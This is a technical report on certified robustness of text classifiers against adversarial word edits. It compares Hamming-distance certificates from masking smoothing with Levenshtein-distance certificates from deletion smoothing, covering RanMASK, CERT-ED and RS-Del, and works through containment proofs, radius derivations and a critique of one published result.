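# Comparing Certified Robustness of Text Classifiers under Levenshtein and Hamming Distance

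## Certificates, threat models and the two distances

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or one of four news topics. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and small changes to the input can flip their output. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier rates "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" as positive. Replacing the first "o" in "worthwhile" with a zero turns the rating negative, as does replacing "spend" with "expend". An adversarial edit is a change of this kind made deliberately to cause an error.

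A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated limit changes the classifier's prediction for a given text. One family of text certificates covers only word replacements, while the other also covers insertions and deletions, so two certificates with the same limit can give quite different guarantees.

### Certificates and attack tests

The usual way to test a classifier's robustness is to attack it. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) reports such a test of the language model BERT, which was used to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. BERT labelled 91% of the unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under one attack that replaces words with synonyms.

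A defence that restores accuracy under one attack may still fail against the next. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, report that attackers broke six of the nine defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, months before it took place. Testing every possible edit is also impractical. Even when each word may be replaced only by a similar word, the median IMDB review has 10<sup>31</sup> variants, according to Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.

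A certificate replaces the search with an argument that covers all variants at once. For a classifier $f$, a text $x$ and a set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of altered texts, it establishes that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{N}(x).$$

Ye and colleagues certified correct predictions on 87.35% of IMDB reviews for a modified BERT. Barring a small sampling error, no attack that uses the synonym lists from the certification can reduce the model's accuracy below that figure.

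A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays constant, so a classifier that mislabels $x$ can have a valid certificate for the wrong label. Most certificates are also sound but not complete, in the terminology of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). If a method certifies a text, the prediction is constant, but a text it fails to certify may also be safe.

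### Threat model, ball and radius

Every certificate is relative to a threat model, the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. For text, the threat model specifies the allowed operations (substitution, insertion, deletion), the unit of edit, the vocabulary for new units, and the budget, or maximum number of edits. The certificate usually does not depend on the attacker's skill. RS-Del, by Huang and colleagues, assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and unlimited computing power.

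Each edit applies to a token, a contiguous chunk of characters such as a word or a piece of a word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) splits texts at white space, so that one edit affects one word, and keeps this split separate from the classifier's internal tokenizer. Changing "movie" to "mov1e" then counts as one edit, the same as changing it to "banana".

The choice of allowed substitute words matters just as much. Jia and colleagues let each word be replaced only by words with similar meanings. Zeng and colleagues object that a defender cannot control the attacker's synonym table, and their proof does not depend on one. Allowing any substitute word gives a stronger guarantee, but the guarantee then also covers changing "good" to "bad", where a reader would want the label to change.

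Given a distance $d$ that counts edits, the ball of radius $r$ around $x$ is the set of all texts within that distance:

$$B_r(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le r\}.$$

The certified radius of a text $x$ is the largest $r$ for which a method can prove that the prediction is constant on the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Each text has its own certified radius, so papers summarise the radii over a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $r$.

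Zeng and colleagues use a toy set of five texts. The classifier mislabels two of them, and the other three have certified radii of 1, 2 and 3. Clean accuracy is 60%, and certified accuracy is 60% at radius 1, 40% at radius 2 and 20% at radius 3 (own calculation). The median certified radius is 1, not 2, because the two mislabelled texts rank below the other three.

### Hamming, Levenshtein and indel distance

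Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. It is undefined for sequences of different lengths. Levenshtein distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Computer scientists call insertions and deletions "indels", as in *An Algorithmic Bridge Between Hamming and Levenshtein Distances* (Goldenberg, Kociumaka and colleagues, 2022). Indel distance is the fewest indels that turn one sequence into the other without substitutions.

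Levenshtein distance has a recursive definition, which Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, adopt for characters and which works equally well for words. If one sequence is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If the first tokens agree, drop both and continue. Otherwise, with $S_{2:}$ for the sequence $S$ without its first token,

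$$d(S, S') = 1 + \min\{\, d(S_{2:}, S'_{2:}),\; d(S_{2:}, S'),\; d(S, S'_{2:}) \,\},$$

where the three options are a substitution, a deletion and an insertion.

Take "I really like the movie" and "Honestly I really like movies", with words as tokens (own calculation). Both have five words:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | I | really | like | the | movie |
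| Second text | Honestly | I | really | like | movies |

The two texts differ at every position, so the Hamming distance is 5. The Levenshtein distance is 3, reached by inserting "Honestly" at the front, deleting "the", and substituting "movies" for "movie". Two edits are not enough. Since the texts have the same length, the edits would have to be two substitutions or one insertion and one deletion. Two substitutions would leave three positions in agreement, but none agree. An insertion and a deletion would leave four of the original words in order, but only three, "I really like", appear in the same order in both texts.

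That shared run is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Every token outside it has to be deleted or inserted, so the indel distance is 5 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 4.

Two milder edits of the same first sentence show how much the distances depend on the edit. The second row below uses a pair from Zeng and colleagues, and the distances were calculated for this report.

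| "I really like the movie" becomes | Hamming | Levenshtein | Indel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly I really like movies" | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| "I truly like this movie" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "I really like the new movie" | none | 1 | 1 |

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) proves that the Levenshtein distance between two texts of equal length never exceeds their Hamming distance. Indel distance can be smaller or larger than Hamming distance, since it counts each substitution as two edits.

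All three distances are symmetric, but *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that this symmetry is lost when an attacker may insert words but not delete them, or the reverse. The defender receives the altered text and has to cover the edits that lead back to the original, so Zargarbashi and colleagues certify over deletions when the attacker can only insert.

### Randomized smoothing in outline

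Most certificates for large text classifiers rest on randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a firm footing for images. The method starts from an ordinary model, the base classifier $f_b$, and builds a second classifier on top of it. Given a text $x$, it makes many noisy copies, runs the base classifier on each and returns the label with the most votes. If $\phi(x)$ is the random process that makes a copy $z$, the vote share of label $y$ is

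$$p_y(x) = \Pr_{z \sim \phi(x)}[f_b(z) = y].$$

For text, the noise is usually one of two kinds. Masking smoothing replaces random words with a mask symbol, and deletion smoothing removes random words. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the vote with the edited sentence "I truly like this movie". They mask two of the five words in each of five copies. The base classifier labels three copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the smoothed prediction is positive.

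The guarantee holds because two texts that differ by a few edits produce many of the same noisy copies, and the base classifier gives identical copies the same label. Each label's vote share can therefore differ only by a limited amount between the two texts, so a label with a large enough lead stays in the lead for every text within a certain distance of the original.

Computing the vote share exactly is infeasible for a text of ordinary length. A 38-word news item has 2<sup>38</sup> deletion patterns, about 275 billion (own calculation), so methods estimate the share by sampling. CERT-ED uses 1,000 sampled copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate its vote share. It uses the second batch to compute a lower confidence bound, a value that the true vote share exceeds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and derives the radius from that bound. If the bound is too low to establish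 a winner, a smoothing method can abstain.

Even when all $n$ copies agree, the bound that Cohen and colleagues give stays below 1. It is $\alpha^{1/n}$, or about 0.99925 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $n = 4{,}000$ (own calculation), and it approaches 1 slowly as $n$ grows.

The certificate thus holds with probability $1-\alpha$. This probability reflects the randomness of the sampling and is unrelated to how likely an attack is. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the setting in CERT-ED, the procedure may assign too large a radius to up to one text in twenty. Cohen and colleagues used 0.001, with 100,000 samples per image. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier remains as fragile as before.

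Certificates can fail in practice. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, attacked smoothed mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, standard attacks changed the label inside the certified ball for more than 30% of the certificates from existing methods. They attribute this to the changing route through the network. That explanation is doubtful, because a network whose route depends on the text is still one fixed function from texts to labels, which is all the smoothing theorems require of the base classifier. Errors in estimating the radius would produce the same symptom.

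Deterministic verification uses the network's weights to calculate how far any allowed edit can move the output, so its guarantee has no failure probability. It usually needs a new derivation for each architecture and is hard to apply to large models. Smoothing needs only the labels that the classifier returns, but it takes around 2,000 runs of the model per input, according to Zargarbashi and colleagues.

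### One radius, two promises

In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared their deletion-based method, CERT-ED, with RanMASK, the masking method of Zeng and colleagues. They tested both on AG-News, a standard dataset of short news items sorted by topic. Clean accuracy was 93.33% for CERT-ED and 93.91% for RanMASK. Both had a median certified radius of 2.

Huang and colleagues state that these two radii are not comparable, since the 2 for RanMASK is a Hamming radius and the 2 for CERT-ED is a Levenshtein radius. Suppose an attacker adds the single word "new" to a news item whose radius is 2 under both methods. CERT-ED still guarantees the label, and would do so after one more edit. RanMASK guarantees nothing, because the longer text lies outside every Hamming ball around the original. Its prediction may well survive the extra word, but there is no proof that it will.

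### How the field came to have both

Certification work began with substitutions because the early tools could handle little else. In 2019, two groups, including Jia and colleagues, adapted interval bound propagation from computer vision. For each position in the text, the method computes a box containing the vectors of all allowed replacement words, then passes the boxes through the network layer by layer to bound the output. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues reached 75% accuracy against adversarial substitutions, compared with 8% for a normally trained model. But the method needs a fixed number of positions, and as Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain, an insertion or deletion changes that number. A 2021 method handled insertions and deletions, but only for small sets of rewriting rules and one older type of network.

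In 2020, Ye and colleagues applied smoothing to text, using random synonyms as the noise, which let them certify models the size of BERT. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, had certified image classifiers by blanking out random pixels. Zeng and colleagues applied that idea to text in 2023 by masking random words, which removed the need for a synonym list. Masking keeps every word's position, so their certificate is still for Hamming distance.

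Malware detection motivated certificates that cover insertions and deletions, because attackers routinely add bytes to a program. In 2023, RS-Del used random byte deletion to reach a certified accuracy of 91% at a Levenshtein radius of 128 bytes for a binary classifier. CERT-ED extended the method in 2024 to natural language and to classifiers with more than two labels. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues produced the first deterministic Levenshtein certificates, for convolutional networks that read characters. On AG-News, they verified 38.80% of texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Later that year, AdaptDel varied the deletion rate with the length of the text.

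Researchers still develop Hamming-distance certificates alongside the newer edit-distance ones. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) covers only substitutions in fixed-length texts and leaves deletions to future work. In their October 2026 paper on large language models, Wang and colleagues define the perturbation ball by Hamming distance and smooth by masking.

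## Which edits each certificate covers

A certificate that a classifier gives the same label to every text in a ball also covers every subset of that ball. The first step in comparing two certificates for the same text is therefore to check whether either ball contains the other. This depends only on the two distances and the two radii, not on the networks. The proofs below treat each word as a token, allow any word as a replacement, and assume that the text has more words than the radius.

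### Levenshtein certificates cover substitutions too

For texts of equal length, Levenshtein distance never exceeds Hamming distance. Suppose two texts differ at $h$ positions. Substituting the right word at each of those positions turns one text into the other in $h$ edits. Levenshtein distance is the length of the shortest route, and this is one route, so the distance is at most $h$. With superscripts for Hamming and Levenshtein balls,

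$$B^{H}_r(x) \subseteq B^{L}_r(x).$$

A Levenshtein certificate of radius $r$ implies a Hamming certificate of radius $r$. If a classifier has Levenshtein radius 2 at "I really like the movie", it must keep its label on "I truly like this movie", which is two substitutions away. RS-Del (Huang et al.) uses this implication to compare its byte-deletion method with a masking method on substitutions.

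A Levenshtein certificate of radius $r$ implies a Hamming certificate of radius $r$, but no larger one. If an attacker replaces $r+1$ words with words that don't occur in the original, each new word requires a separate edit, so the Levenshtein distance is $r+1$ and the altered text lies outside the certified ball.

A Hamming certificate of any radius does not imply a Levenshtein certificate of radius 1, because a Hamming ball contains only texts of the same length as the original, and inserting a word changes the length. Chaining overlapping Hamming certificates does not cover the insertion either, because balls around texts of different lengths, such as five and six words, never overlap.

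A classifier's true Hamming radius can be much larger than its true Levenshtein radius. An artificial example is a classifier that labels a text "positive" if it has an odd number of words and "negative" otherwise. Its Hamming radius is as large as the text allows because substituting words never changes the label, but its Levenshtein radius is 0 because inserting one word always does.

Masking smoothing would certify this classifier as highly robust, because masked copies keep the word count and so all the votes agree. Under deletion smoothing, the copies have random lengths, and the votes split almost evenly on a text of ordinary length. Real classifiers are less extreme, but CERT-ED suggests that masking may have an advantage on short texts because it preserves length, which can carry information about the label. An attacker can alter that information by inserting or deleting words.

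### Padding and shifted words

Many systems force every text to a fixed length, by adding padding symbols to short texts and cutting long ones. Hamming distance is then always defined, and one might hope that a Hamming certificate would cover insertions after all. It mostly does not, because one early insertion moves every later word. Moving the first letter of "abcdef" to the end has the same effect:

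| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a | b | c | d | e | f |
| Altered | b | c | d | e | f | a |

All six positions differ, so the Hamming distance is 6. The Levenshtein distance is 2: delete "a" at the front and insert it at the end. One edit is not enough, because a single edit that preserves length must be a substitution, which would leave the other five positions matching. With 100 different symbols instead of six, the Hamming distance would be 100, but the Levenshtein distance would still be 2. RS-Del (Huang et al.) makes the same point about programs, where a few edits that leave the file size unchanged can produce a very large Hamming distance.

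If "I really like the movie" is padded to eight positions, adding "Honestly" at the front changes the first six, because all five words move and the last one replaces a padding symbol. Adding a word at the end changes only one position. In general, an insertion with $m$ words after it changes up to $m+1$ positions (own calculation). A Hamming certificate of radius $r$ on the padded text therefore covers an arbitrary insertion only if at most $r-1$ words follow it and the certificate lets the attacker overwrite padding. For a 38-word news item and radius 2, such a certificate covers arbitrary insertions only at the end of the text and just before the last word.

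Cutting texts to a fixed length also affects Levenshtein certificates. If a system cuts the text before smoothing, an inserted word pushes another word off the end. The smoothed classifier then receives a text up to two edits away from the original cut text, so each insertion can use up two units of the radius. This does not happen if the base classifier cuts the text, because the certificate then applies to the full text.

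Text-CRS, a smoothing method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, explicitly allows for shifts. It places the words in $n$ slots and limits both the number of changed slots and the total distance that the slots' contents move. Huang and colleagues calculated in CERT-ED how large these limits must be for the certificate to cover every single-word deletion. Deleting the first of $n$ words moves the other $n-1$ words by one slot each and the emptied slot $n-1$ places to the end, for a total movement of $2(n-1)$. Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most $n$, even when every vote agrees. It can therefore cover every single-word deletion only if $2(n-1) \le n$, which limits it to texts of one or two words. For a 38-word text, the certificate would have to allow a total movement of 74, but it can allow at most 38.

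They conclude that the method's edit-distance radius is 0 for longer texts, and they left it out of their experiments. This follows for the ball as a whole, because it has to include edits at the worst position. But deleting word $i$ counts as only $2(n-i)$, so on the 38-word item Text-CRS could still cover the deletion of any one of the last 19 words (own calculation). A certificate that misses even one text at distance 1 has a radius of 0, even if it covers many other edits.

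### Certificates for a single operation

Some certificates cover only insertions, only deletions, or only substitutions. Insertions lengthen a text, deletions shorten it, and substitutions keep its length the same, so the sets of texts covered by these three kinds of certificate share only the original text. A certificate against five insertions therefore gives no guarantee against one deletion. Whatever their radii, no certificate of one kind covers all the texts that another kind covers, unless one of the radii is 0.

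Together, deletion, insertion and substitution certificates of radius 1 are equivalent to a Levenshtein certificate of radius 1, because every single edit is one of these three kinds. This is no longer true at radius 2, because none of the three certificates covers a mix of edits. For example, "I truly like the new movie" differs from "I really like the movie" by one substitution and one insertion. Deletions and substitutions can't lengthen a sentence, and insertions can't remove "really", so the edited sentence lies outside all three balls at any radius.

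For certificates that cover insertions or deletions alone, the direction in which edits are counted matters. Published definitions differ on this, though both conventions are sound. CERT-ED counts the edits that lead from a neighbouring text to the text $x$ being certified, so its insertion ball contains texts shorter than $x$. AdaptDel counts the edits that lead from $x$ to the neighbouring text, so its insertion ball contains texts longer than $x$.

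RS-Del uses the same convention as CERT-ED. With a deletion rate of 90% and a vote share of 0.99, the formulas Huang and colleagues give for RS-Del certify $x$ against the removal of up to 37 words but the addition of only 6 (own calculation). The 37 appears in the row for insertions, so someone who computes it on a clean text and reads it as protection against inserted words overstates the guarantee sixfold.

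### Indel certificates

Indel distance counts each substitution as two edits, so any text within Levenshtein distance $r$ is within indel distance $2r$. In the other direction, a sequence of insertions and deletions is also a valid Levenshtein route, so Levenshtein distance never exceeds indel distance. With $B^I$ for the indel ball,

$$B^{I}_r(x) \subseteq B^{L}_r(x) \subseteq B^{I}_{2r}(x).$$

The Hamming ball of radius $r$ lies inside the Levenshtein ball of radius $r$, and each substitution can be made with one deletion and one insertion, so an indel certificate of radius $2r$ implies a Hamming certificate of radius $r$. The factor of two is necessary. An indel certificate of radius 1 covers no substitutions, and one of radius 3 misses "I truly like this movie", which has Hamming distance 2 from the original but indel distance 4.

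The table gives the largest radius that each certificate guarantees under the other distances, if nothing else is known about the classifier (own calculation). The brackets $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ mean rounding down.

| Certificate of radius $r$ | Hamming | Levenshtein | Indel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | $r$ | 0 | 0 |
| Levenshtein | $r$ | $r$ | $r$ |
| Indel | $\lfloor r/2 \rfloor$ | $\lfloor r/2 \rfloor$ | $r$ |
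| Insertions only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletions only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These conversions are always valid, but they can give a much smaller radius than a method could prove directly. At the same 90% deletion rate and vote share of 0.99, RS-Del gives an indel radius of 6. Converting this gives a Levenshtein radius of 3, while applying RS-Del's Levenshtein formula to the same votes gives 6 (own calculation). When a method has a proof for the distance in question, it is better to use that proof than a conversion.

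### A partial order

Research on image classifiers faced the same problem when certified regions were no longer always balls. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) certify ellipsoids, which extend further in some directions than in others. They call one certificate superior to another if and only if its region is a strict superset of the other's and both classifiers predict the same label for the input. To compare an ellipsoid with a ball, they find the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid and compare the two balls. Text certificates can be compared in a similar way because the Levenshtein ball contains the Hamming ball.

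Ranking by containment gives a partial order, which means that some pairs have no ranking. Consider a Levenshtein certificate of radius $a$ and a Hamming certificate of radius $b$ for the same text and label:

- If $a$ is at least 1 and at least as large as $b$, the Levenshtein certificate is superior. It covers everything the Hamming certificate covers, and insertions and deletions as well.
- If $a$ is at least 1 but smaller than $b$, neither is superior. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, only the Hamming certificate covers three substitutions by new words, and only the Levenshtein certificate covers one insertion.
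- If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is at least 1, the Hamming certificate is superior, since the Levenshtein ball contains only the original text.

Eiras and colleagues also measure the volume of each region, because containment does not show how much one certificate improves on another. For text, the equivalent is the number of texts in the ball. This count can rank any two certificates, even when neither region contains the other, but it does not show which texts each certificate covers.

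Calling the larger set better also assumes that the correct label is the same throughout it. Substituting "bad" for "good" already violates this assumption, and insertions can too. A classifier with Levenshtein radius 1 at "The film was good" must give "The film was not good" the same label, an error that a Hamming certificate does not force. The larger set is more clearly an advantage for spam or malware detection, where a few edits rarely change the correct answer.

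### Are the two radii comparable?

Huang and colleagues state that the CERT-ED and RanMASK radii are not comparable. This is correct in the sense that the two sets of numbers should not be read side by side, since a difference of one between a CERT-ED radius and a RanMASK radius does not correspond to any fixed number of edits.

CERT-ED's certificate covers substitutions as well as insertions and deletions, so each text's Hamming radius is at least its Levenshtein radius. CERT-ED's median radius over a test set and its certified accuracy at any given radius are therefore also at least as high under Hamming distance as under Levenshtein distance. On SatNews, a dataset for detecting satirical news, the reported median radius is 8 for CERT-ED under Levenshtein distance and 7 for RanMASK under Hamming distance. CERT-ED therefore has the larger median even if the attacker may only substitute words.

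A Levenshtein certificate also covers the same number of substitutions, but a Hamming certificate doesn't cover insertions or deletions. On AG-News, with 90% of the words deleted or masked, the median certified radius is 3 in Levenshtein distance for CERT-ED and 4 in Hamming distance for RanMASK. CERT-ED's median Hamming radius is therefore at least 3, and the radius formulas show that it is exactly 3, because CERT-ED assigns the same radius whether an attacker can only substitute words or can also insert and delete them. RanMASK certifies more substitutions at the median, but it doesn't cover even one added word, so neither method is better overall at these settings.

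Medians are also not enough to rank two certificates by containment, which requires both radii for the same text. A median describes the whole test set, and the text at the median for one method may have a very different radius under the other.

### A missing certificate is not a weakness

According to the table of conversions, RanMASK has a guaranteed Levenshtein radius of 0 on every text. The classifier may still withstand Levenshtein edits, because certificates of this kind are sound but not complete. Showing that a classifier is vulnerable requires an altered text inside the ball that receives a different label.

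Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how often a text without a certificate is in fact safe. They trained small convolutional networks that read characters, and for each of 1,000 AG-News texts they ran the network on every text within one character edit, up to 85,686 variants per item. This exhaustive check gives the true answer, which they compared with two certification methods on the same networks. The figures are averages over three training runs with one of their training settings:

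| AG-News, one character edit | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Correct on the unaltered text | 65.23% |
| Correct on every variant | 47.87% |
| Certified by their own method | 32.33% |
| Certified by interval bound propagation | 27.77% |

Their own method left 32.90% of the texts correctly classified but without a certificate. This share consisted of 15.54 percentage points that were safe and 17.36 that were vulnerable (own calculation), so in this experiment a correctly classified text without a certificate was about as likely to be safe as vulnerable.

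The certified share of texts can depend more on the verification method than on the network. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the exhaustive check found 39.68% of texts safe. Interval bound propagation certified 33.94% and the newer method only 14.68%, on the same networks with the same allowed edits. Using the certified share to measure vulnerability would therefore give very different results for the same networks.

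At two character edits, the exhaustive check became too slow. On AG-News, the strongest attack tried left 32.97% of texts correctly classified, while the certificates covered 11.60%. That leaves 21.37% of texts (own calculation) with neither a proof nor a successful attack, so the true share of robust texts could be anywhere between 11.60% and 32.97%.

A certificate can also be missing because of texts that no attacker would use. Huang and colleagues note in RS-Del that an attacker who alters malware has to keep the program working, whereas the Levenshtein ball also includes broken versions of the file. If the prediction changes only on files that no longer run, the ball cannot be certified, even though the detector is safe against every useful attack within that distance.

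## How masking and deletion produce a certified radius

Both certificates bound how many votes an attacker's edits can change. The derivations below treat the vote shares as known. In practice, each method uses a lower confidence bound for the winner's share and, if the certificate also depends on the runner-up's share, an upper confidence bound for that share.

### Masking: the chance that an altered word survives

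RanMASK, the method of Zeng and colleagues, picks $k$ of a text's $n$ words uniformly at random, keeps them and masks the rest. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ equally likely sets of kept words, and $\binom{n-r}{k}$ of them avoid all the altered positions. The chance that at least one altered word survives the masking is therefore

$$\Delta_r = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

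"I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" differ at positions 2 and 4. If the method keeps three of the five words, only one of the ten possible sets, positions 1, 3 and 5, avoids both changes, so $\Delta_2 = 0.9$. If it keeps one word, three of the five choices avoid both changes, and $\Delta_2$ falls to 0.4 (own calculation). Masking more words hides the attacker's changes more often but leaves the base classifier with fewer words to use.

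When no altered word survives, the two texts produce the same masked copy and the same vote. The attacker can gain only from the other copies, which make up a fraction $\Delta_r$ of the total. At worst, all of them voted for the winning label $y$ before the attack and none do afterwards, so

$$p_y(x') \ge p_y(x) - \Delta_r.$$

A label with more than half of the votes always wins. The certificate therefore holds for $r$ substitutions if $p_y(x) - \Delta_r > 1/2$, and the certified radius is the largest $r$ that satisfies this condition. Levine and Feizi derived this condition for images.

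### The factor β is an estimate

Zeng and colleagues aim for a larger radius by multiplying $\Delta_r$ by a factor $\beta$:

$$p_y(x') \ge p_y(x) - \beta\,\Delta_r.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of votes for $y$ among copies of the original text that keep at least one of the $r$ positions. If the classifier already assigns another label to some of these copies, the attacker can't reduce the vote for $y$ by changing them. The inequality is a theorem, and setting $\beta = 1$ recovers the earlier condition.

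$\beta$ is difficult to determine because it depends on which positions the attacker changes. A certificate has to cover every choice, so it needs the largest $\beta$ over all sets of $r$ positions. A 38-word text has 501,942 sets of five positions (own calculation). Zeng and colleagues instead averaged $\beta$ over 200 random sets and found that the average was almost equal to $p_y(x)$. In their experiments, they set $\beta$ to the observed vote share.

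The close match arises because the average $\beta$ over random sets of $r$ positions is exactly $p_y(x)$ for any classifier (own calculation). Whichever $k$ words a copy keeps, a random set of $r$ positions overlaps them with the same probability, $\Delta_r$, so selecting the copies that overlap the set gives every copy equal weight on average. The experiment could only confirm this identity, and it has no bearing on the worst case, where an attacker picks the positions that matter most.

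A small example shows that the estimate can certify a text that is not robust (own calculation). Take a ten-word review in which "love" appears once, and keep four words per copy. Of the 210 possible copies, 84 contain "love" and 126 do not. Suppose the base classifier labels all 84 of the first group and 100 of the second as positive, so that the positive share is 184/210, or 0.876. For one substitution, $\Delta_1 = 0.4$. The test with the estimated $\beta$ gives

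$$0.876 - 0.876 \times 0.4 = 0.526,$$

which is above one half, so the method certifies a radius of 1. Now the attacker replaces "love" with "hate", and the base classifier labels every copy containing "hate" as negative. Only 100 of the 210 copies remain positive, and the prediction flips. With $\beta = 1$, the test gives 0.476 and correctly refuses the certificate.

### What this does to the five-word claim

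In 2023, Zeng and colleagues reported that they could certify over half of AG-News texts against any change of five words, with either 90% or 95% of the words masked. The table shows what a certificate requires for a 38-word text, about the AG-News average, when the method masks 90% of the words and keeps four (own calculation).

| Words replaced | $\Delta_r$ | Vote share needed, $\beta = 1$ | Vote share needed, estimated $\beta$ |
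|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.605 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.702 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 0.791 | 0.705 |
| 4 | 0.372 | 0.872 | 0.796 |
| 5 | 0.446 | 0.946 | 0.902 |
| 6 | 0.513 | impossible | impossible |

The reported figure also appears to be one too high because of how the published procedure counts edits. The procedure starts at zero, adds one after each successful test and returns the count when a test fails, so it returns the first number of edits that it could not certify. The results on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, also suggest this error. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 1 on SST-2 with only 20% masking. At that rate, a replaced word survives in about 80% of the copies, so the left side of their test can't rise much above 0.2, far below the required 0.5.

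Huang and colleagues later reran RanMASK on AG-News and obtained median radii of 2, 4 and 4 with 80%, 90% and 95% masking. Each is one lower than in the 2023 paper, which reports 3, 5 and 5. This fits the explanation above, although differences in training could have contributed.

If the correct 2023 figure at 90% masking is four, at least half of the texts had a vote share of about 0.796 or more. On a text of average length, that share is enough to prove a radius of three words, but proving four requires 0.872. The median proven radius is therefore about three or four words, and the claim of five is unsupported.

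### Deletion: two texts that share copies

Deletion smoothing removes each word independently with probability $q$ and joins the remaining words, so the base classifier receives a shorter text that does not show where the missing words were. Deletion can therefore certify robustness to insertions, unlike masking.

Suppose an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I really like the new movie". With probability $q$, deletion smoothing removes "new", and the other five words are randomly deleted just as they would be in the original sentence. A fraction $q$ of the votes on the longer text therefore follows the same distribution as the votes on the original, and the attacker can affect only the remaining $1-q$. Under masking, every copy of the longer text has six positions and every copy of the original has five, so the two texts never share a copy and this argument doesn't apply.

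The same reasoning covers a deletion, with the roles of the two texts exchanged. It also covers a substitution, because if the smoothing removes "movie" from one text and "film" from the other, the remaining texts are identical. Smoothing needs only that similar texts produce similar distributions of copies, and random deletion achieves this for all three operations. In RS-Del, Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the noise has to imitate the attacker's operations. Random deletion also makes the copies shorter, which saves computation.

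For several edits at once, the proof uses the longest common subsequence of the original text $x$ and the altered text $\bar{x}$. Let $a$ be the number of words in $x$ outside this shared sequence, and $b$ the number of words in $\bar{x}$ outside it. The argument has four steps:

1. The smoothing removes all $a$ unshared words from $x$ with probability $q^a$. What remains is then some selection of the shared words.
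2. Each such selection can also arise from $\bar{x}$, if the smoothing removes its $b$ unshared words. The copy is the same, so the vote is the same.
3. A given selection is $q^{b-a}$ times as likely to arise from $\bar{x}$ as from $x$, because the two cases differ only in the number of words removed.
4. The copies of $x$ that keep an unshared word make up $1-q^a$ of the total. Even if all of them voted for $y$, the matched copies still hold at least $p_y(x) - (1-q^a)$ of the votes for $y$.

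Multiplying the last figure by the ratio from step 3 gives a lower bound on the vote share after the attack. For the upper bound, assume that every unmatched copy of $\bar{x}$ votes for the label in question:

$$q^{\,b-a}\big(p_y(x) - 1 + q^a\big) \;\le\; p_y(\bar{x}) \;\le\; q^{\,b-a}\,p_y(x) + 1 - q^b.$$

The lower bound comes from RS-Del, and CERT-ED added the upper bound. One line of the proof in the RS-Del appendix has a minus sign before the last power of $q$ that should be a plus sign, but the theorem is correct. Step 3 assumes the same deletion rate for both texts, so AdaptDel, whose rate depends on the text's length, needs a different ratio.

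"I really like the movie" and "Honestly I really like movies" share the sequence "I really like", so $a$ and $b$ are both 2. With a deletion rate of 0.9 and a vote share of 0.95 on the first text, the share on the second is at least $0.95 - 1 + 0.81 = 0.76$ (own calculation).

### What the runner-up adds

With two labels, the winner's share of the votes determines the runner-up's, but with more labels, the losing votes may be split among several of them. RS-Del's general condition does not account for this split and requires the winner to keep at least half of the votes, while CERT-ED requires only that the winner stay ahead of the runner-up.

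Suppose four news topics receive 65%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the votes at a deletion rate of 0.9. The RS-Del condition gives a Levenshtein radius of 1, and the CERT-ED condition gives 2 (own calculation). However, CERT-ED also requires an estimate of the runner-up's share, and the bounds on the winner and the runner-up must hold jointly with the stated confidence.

### Why substitution is the worst case

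Write $L = p_y(x) - p_{y'}(x)$ for the winner's lead over the runner-up $y'$. Suppose the attacker makes $i$ insertions, $e$ deletions and $s$ substitutions. A deletion removes a word from the original, an insertion adds a new one, and a substitution does both. This gives $a = e+s$ and $b = i+s$. Subtracting the runner-up's upper bound from the winner's lower bound leaves a guaranteed lead of

$$L' = 2q^{\,i+s} - 1 - q^{\,i-e}(1-L).$$

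The certificate holds as long as $L'$ is positive. To find the worst mix of edits, keep their total number fixed and exchange one kind for another (own calculation, in line with the published proofs):

- Exchanging an insertion for a substitution leaves $i+s$ unchanged and lowers $i-e$ by one. The subtracted term grows, so the lead shrinks.
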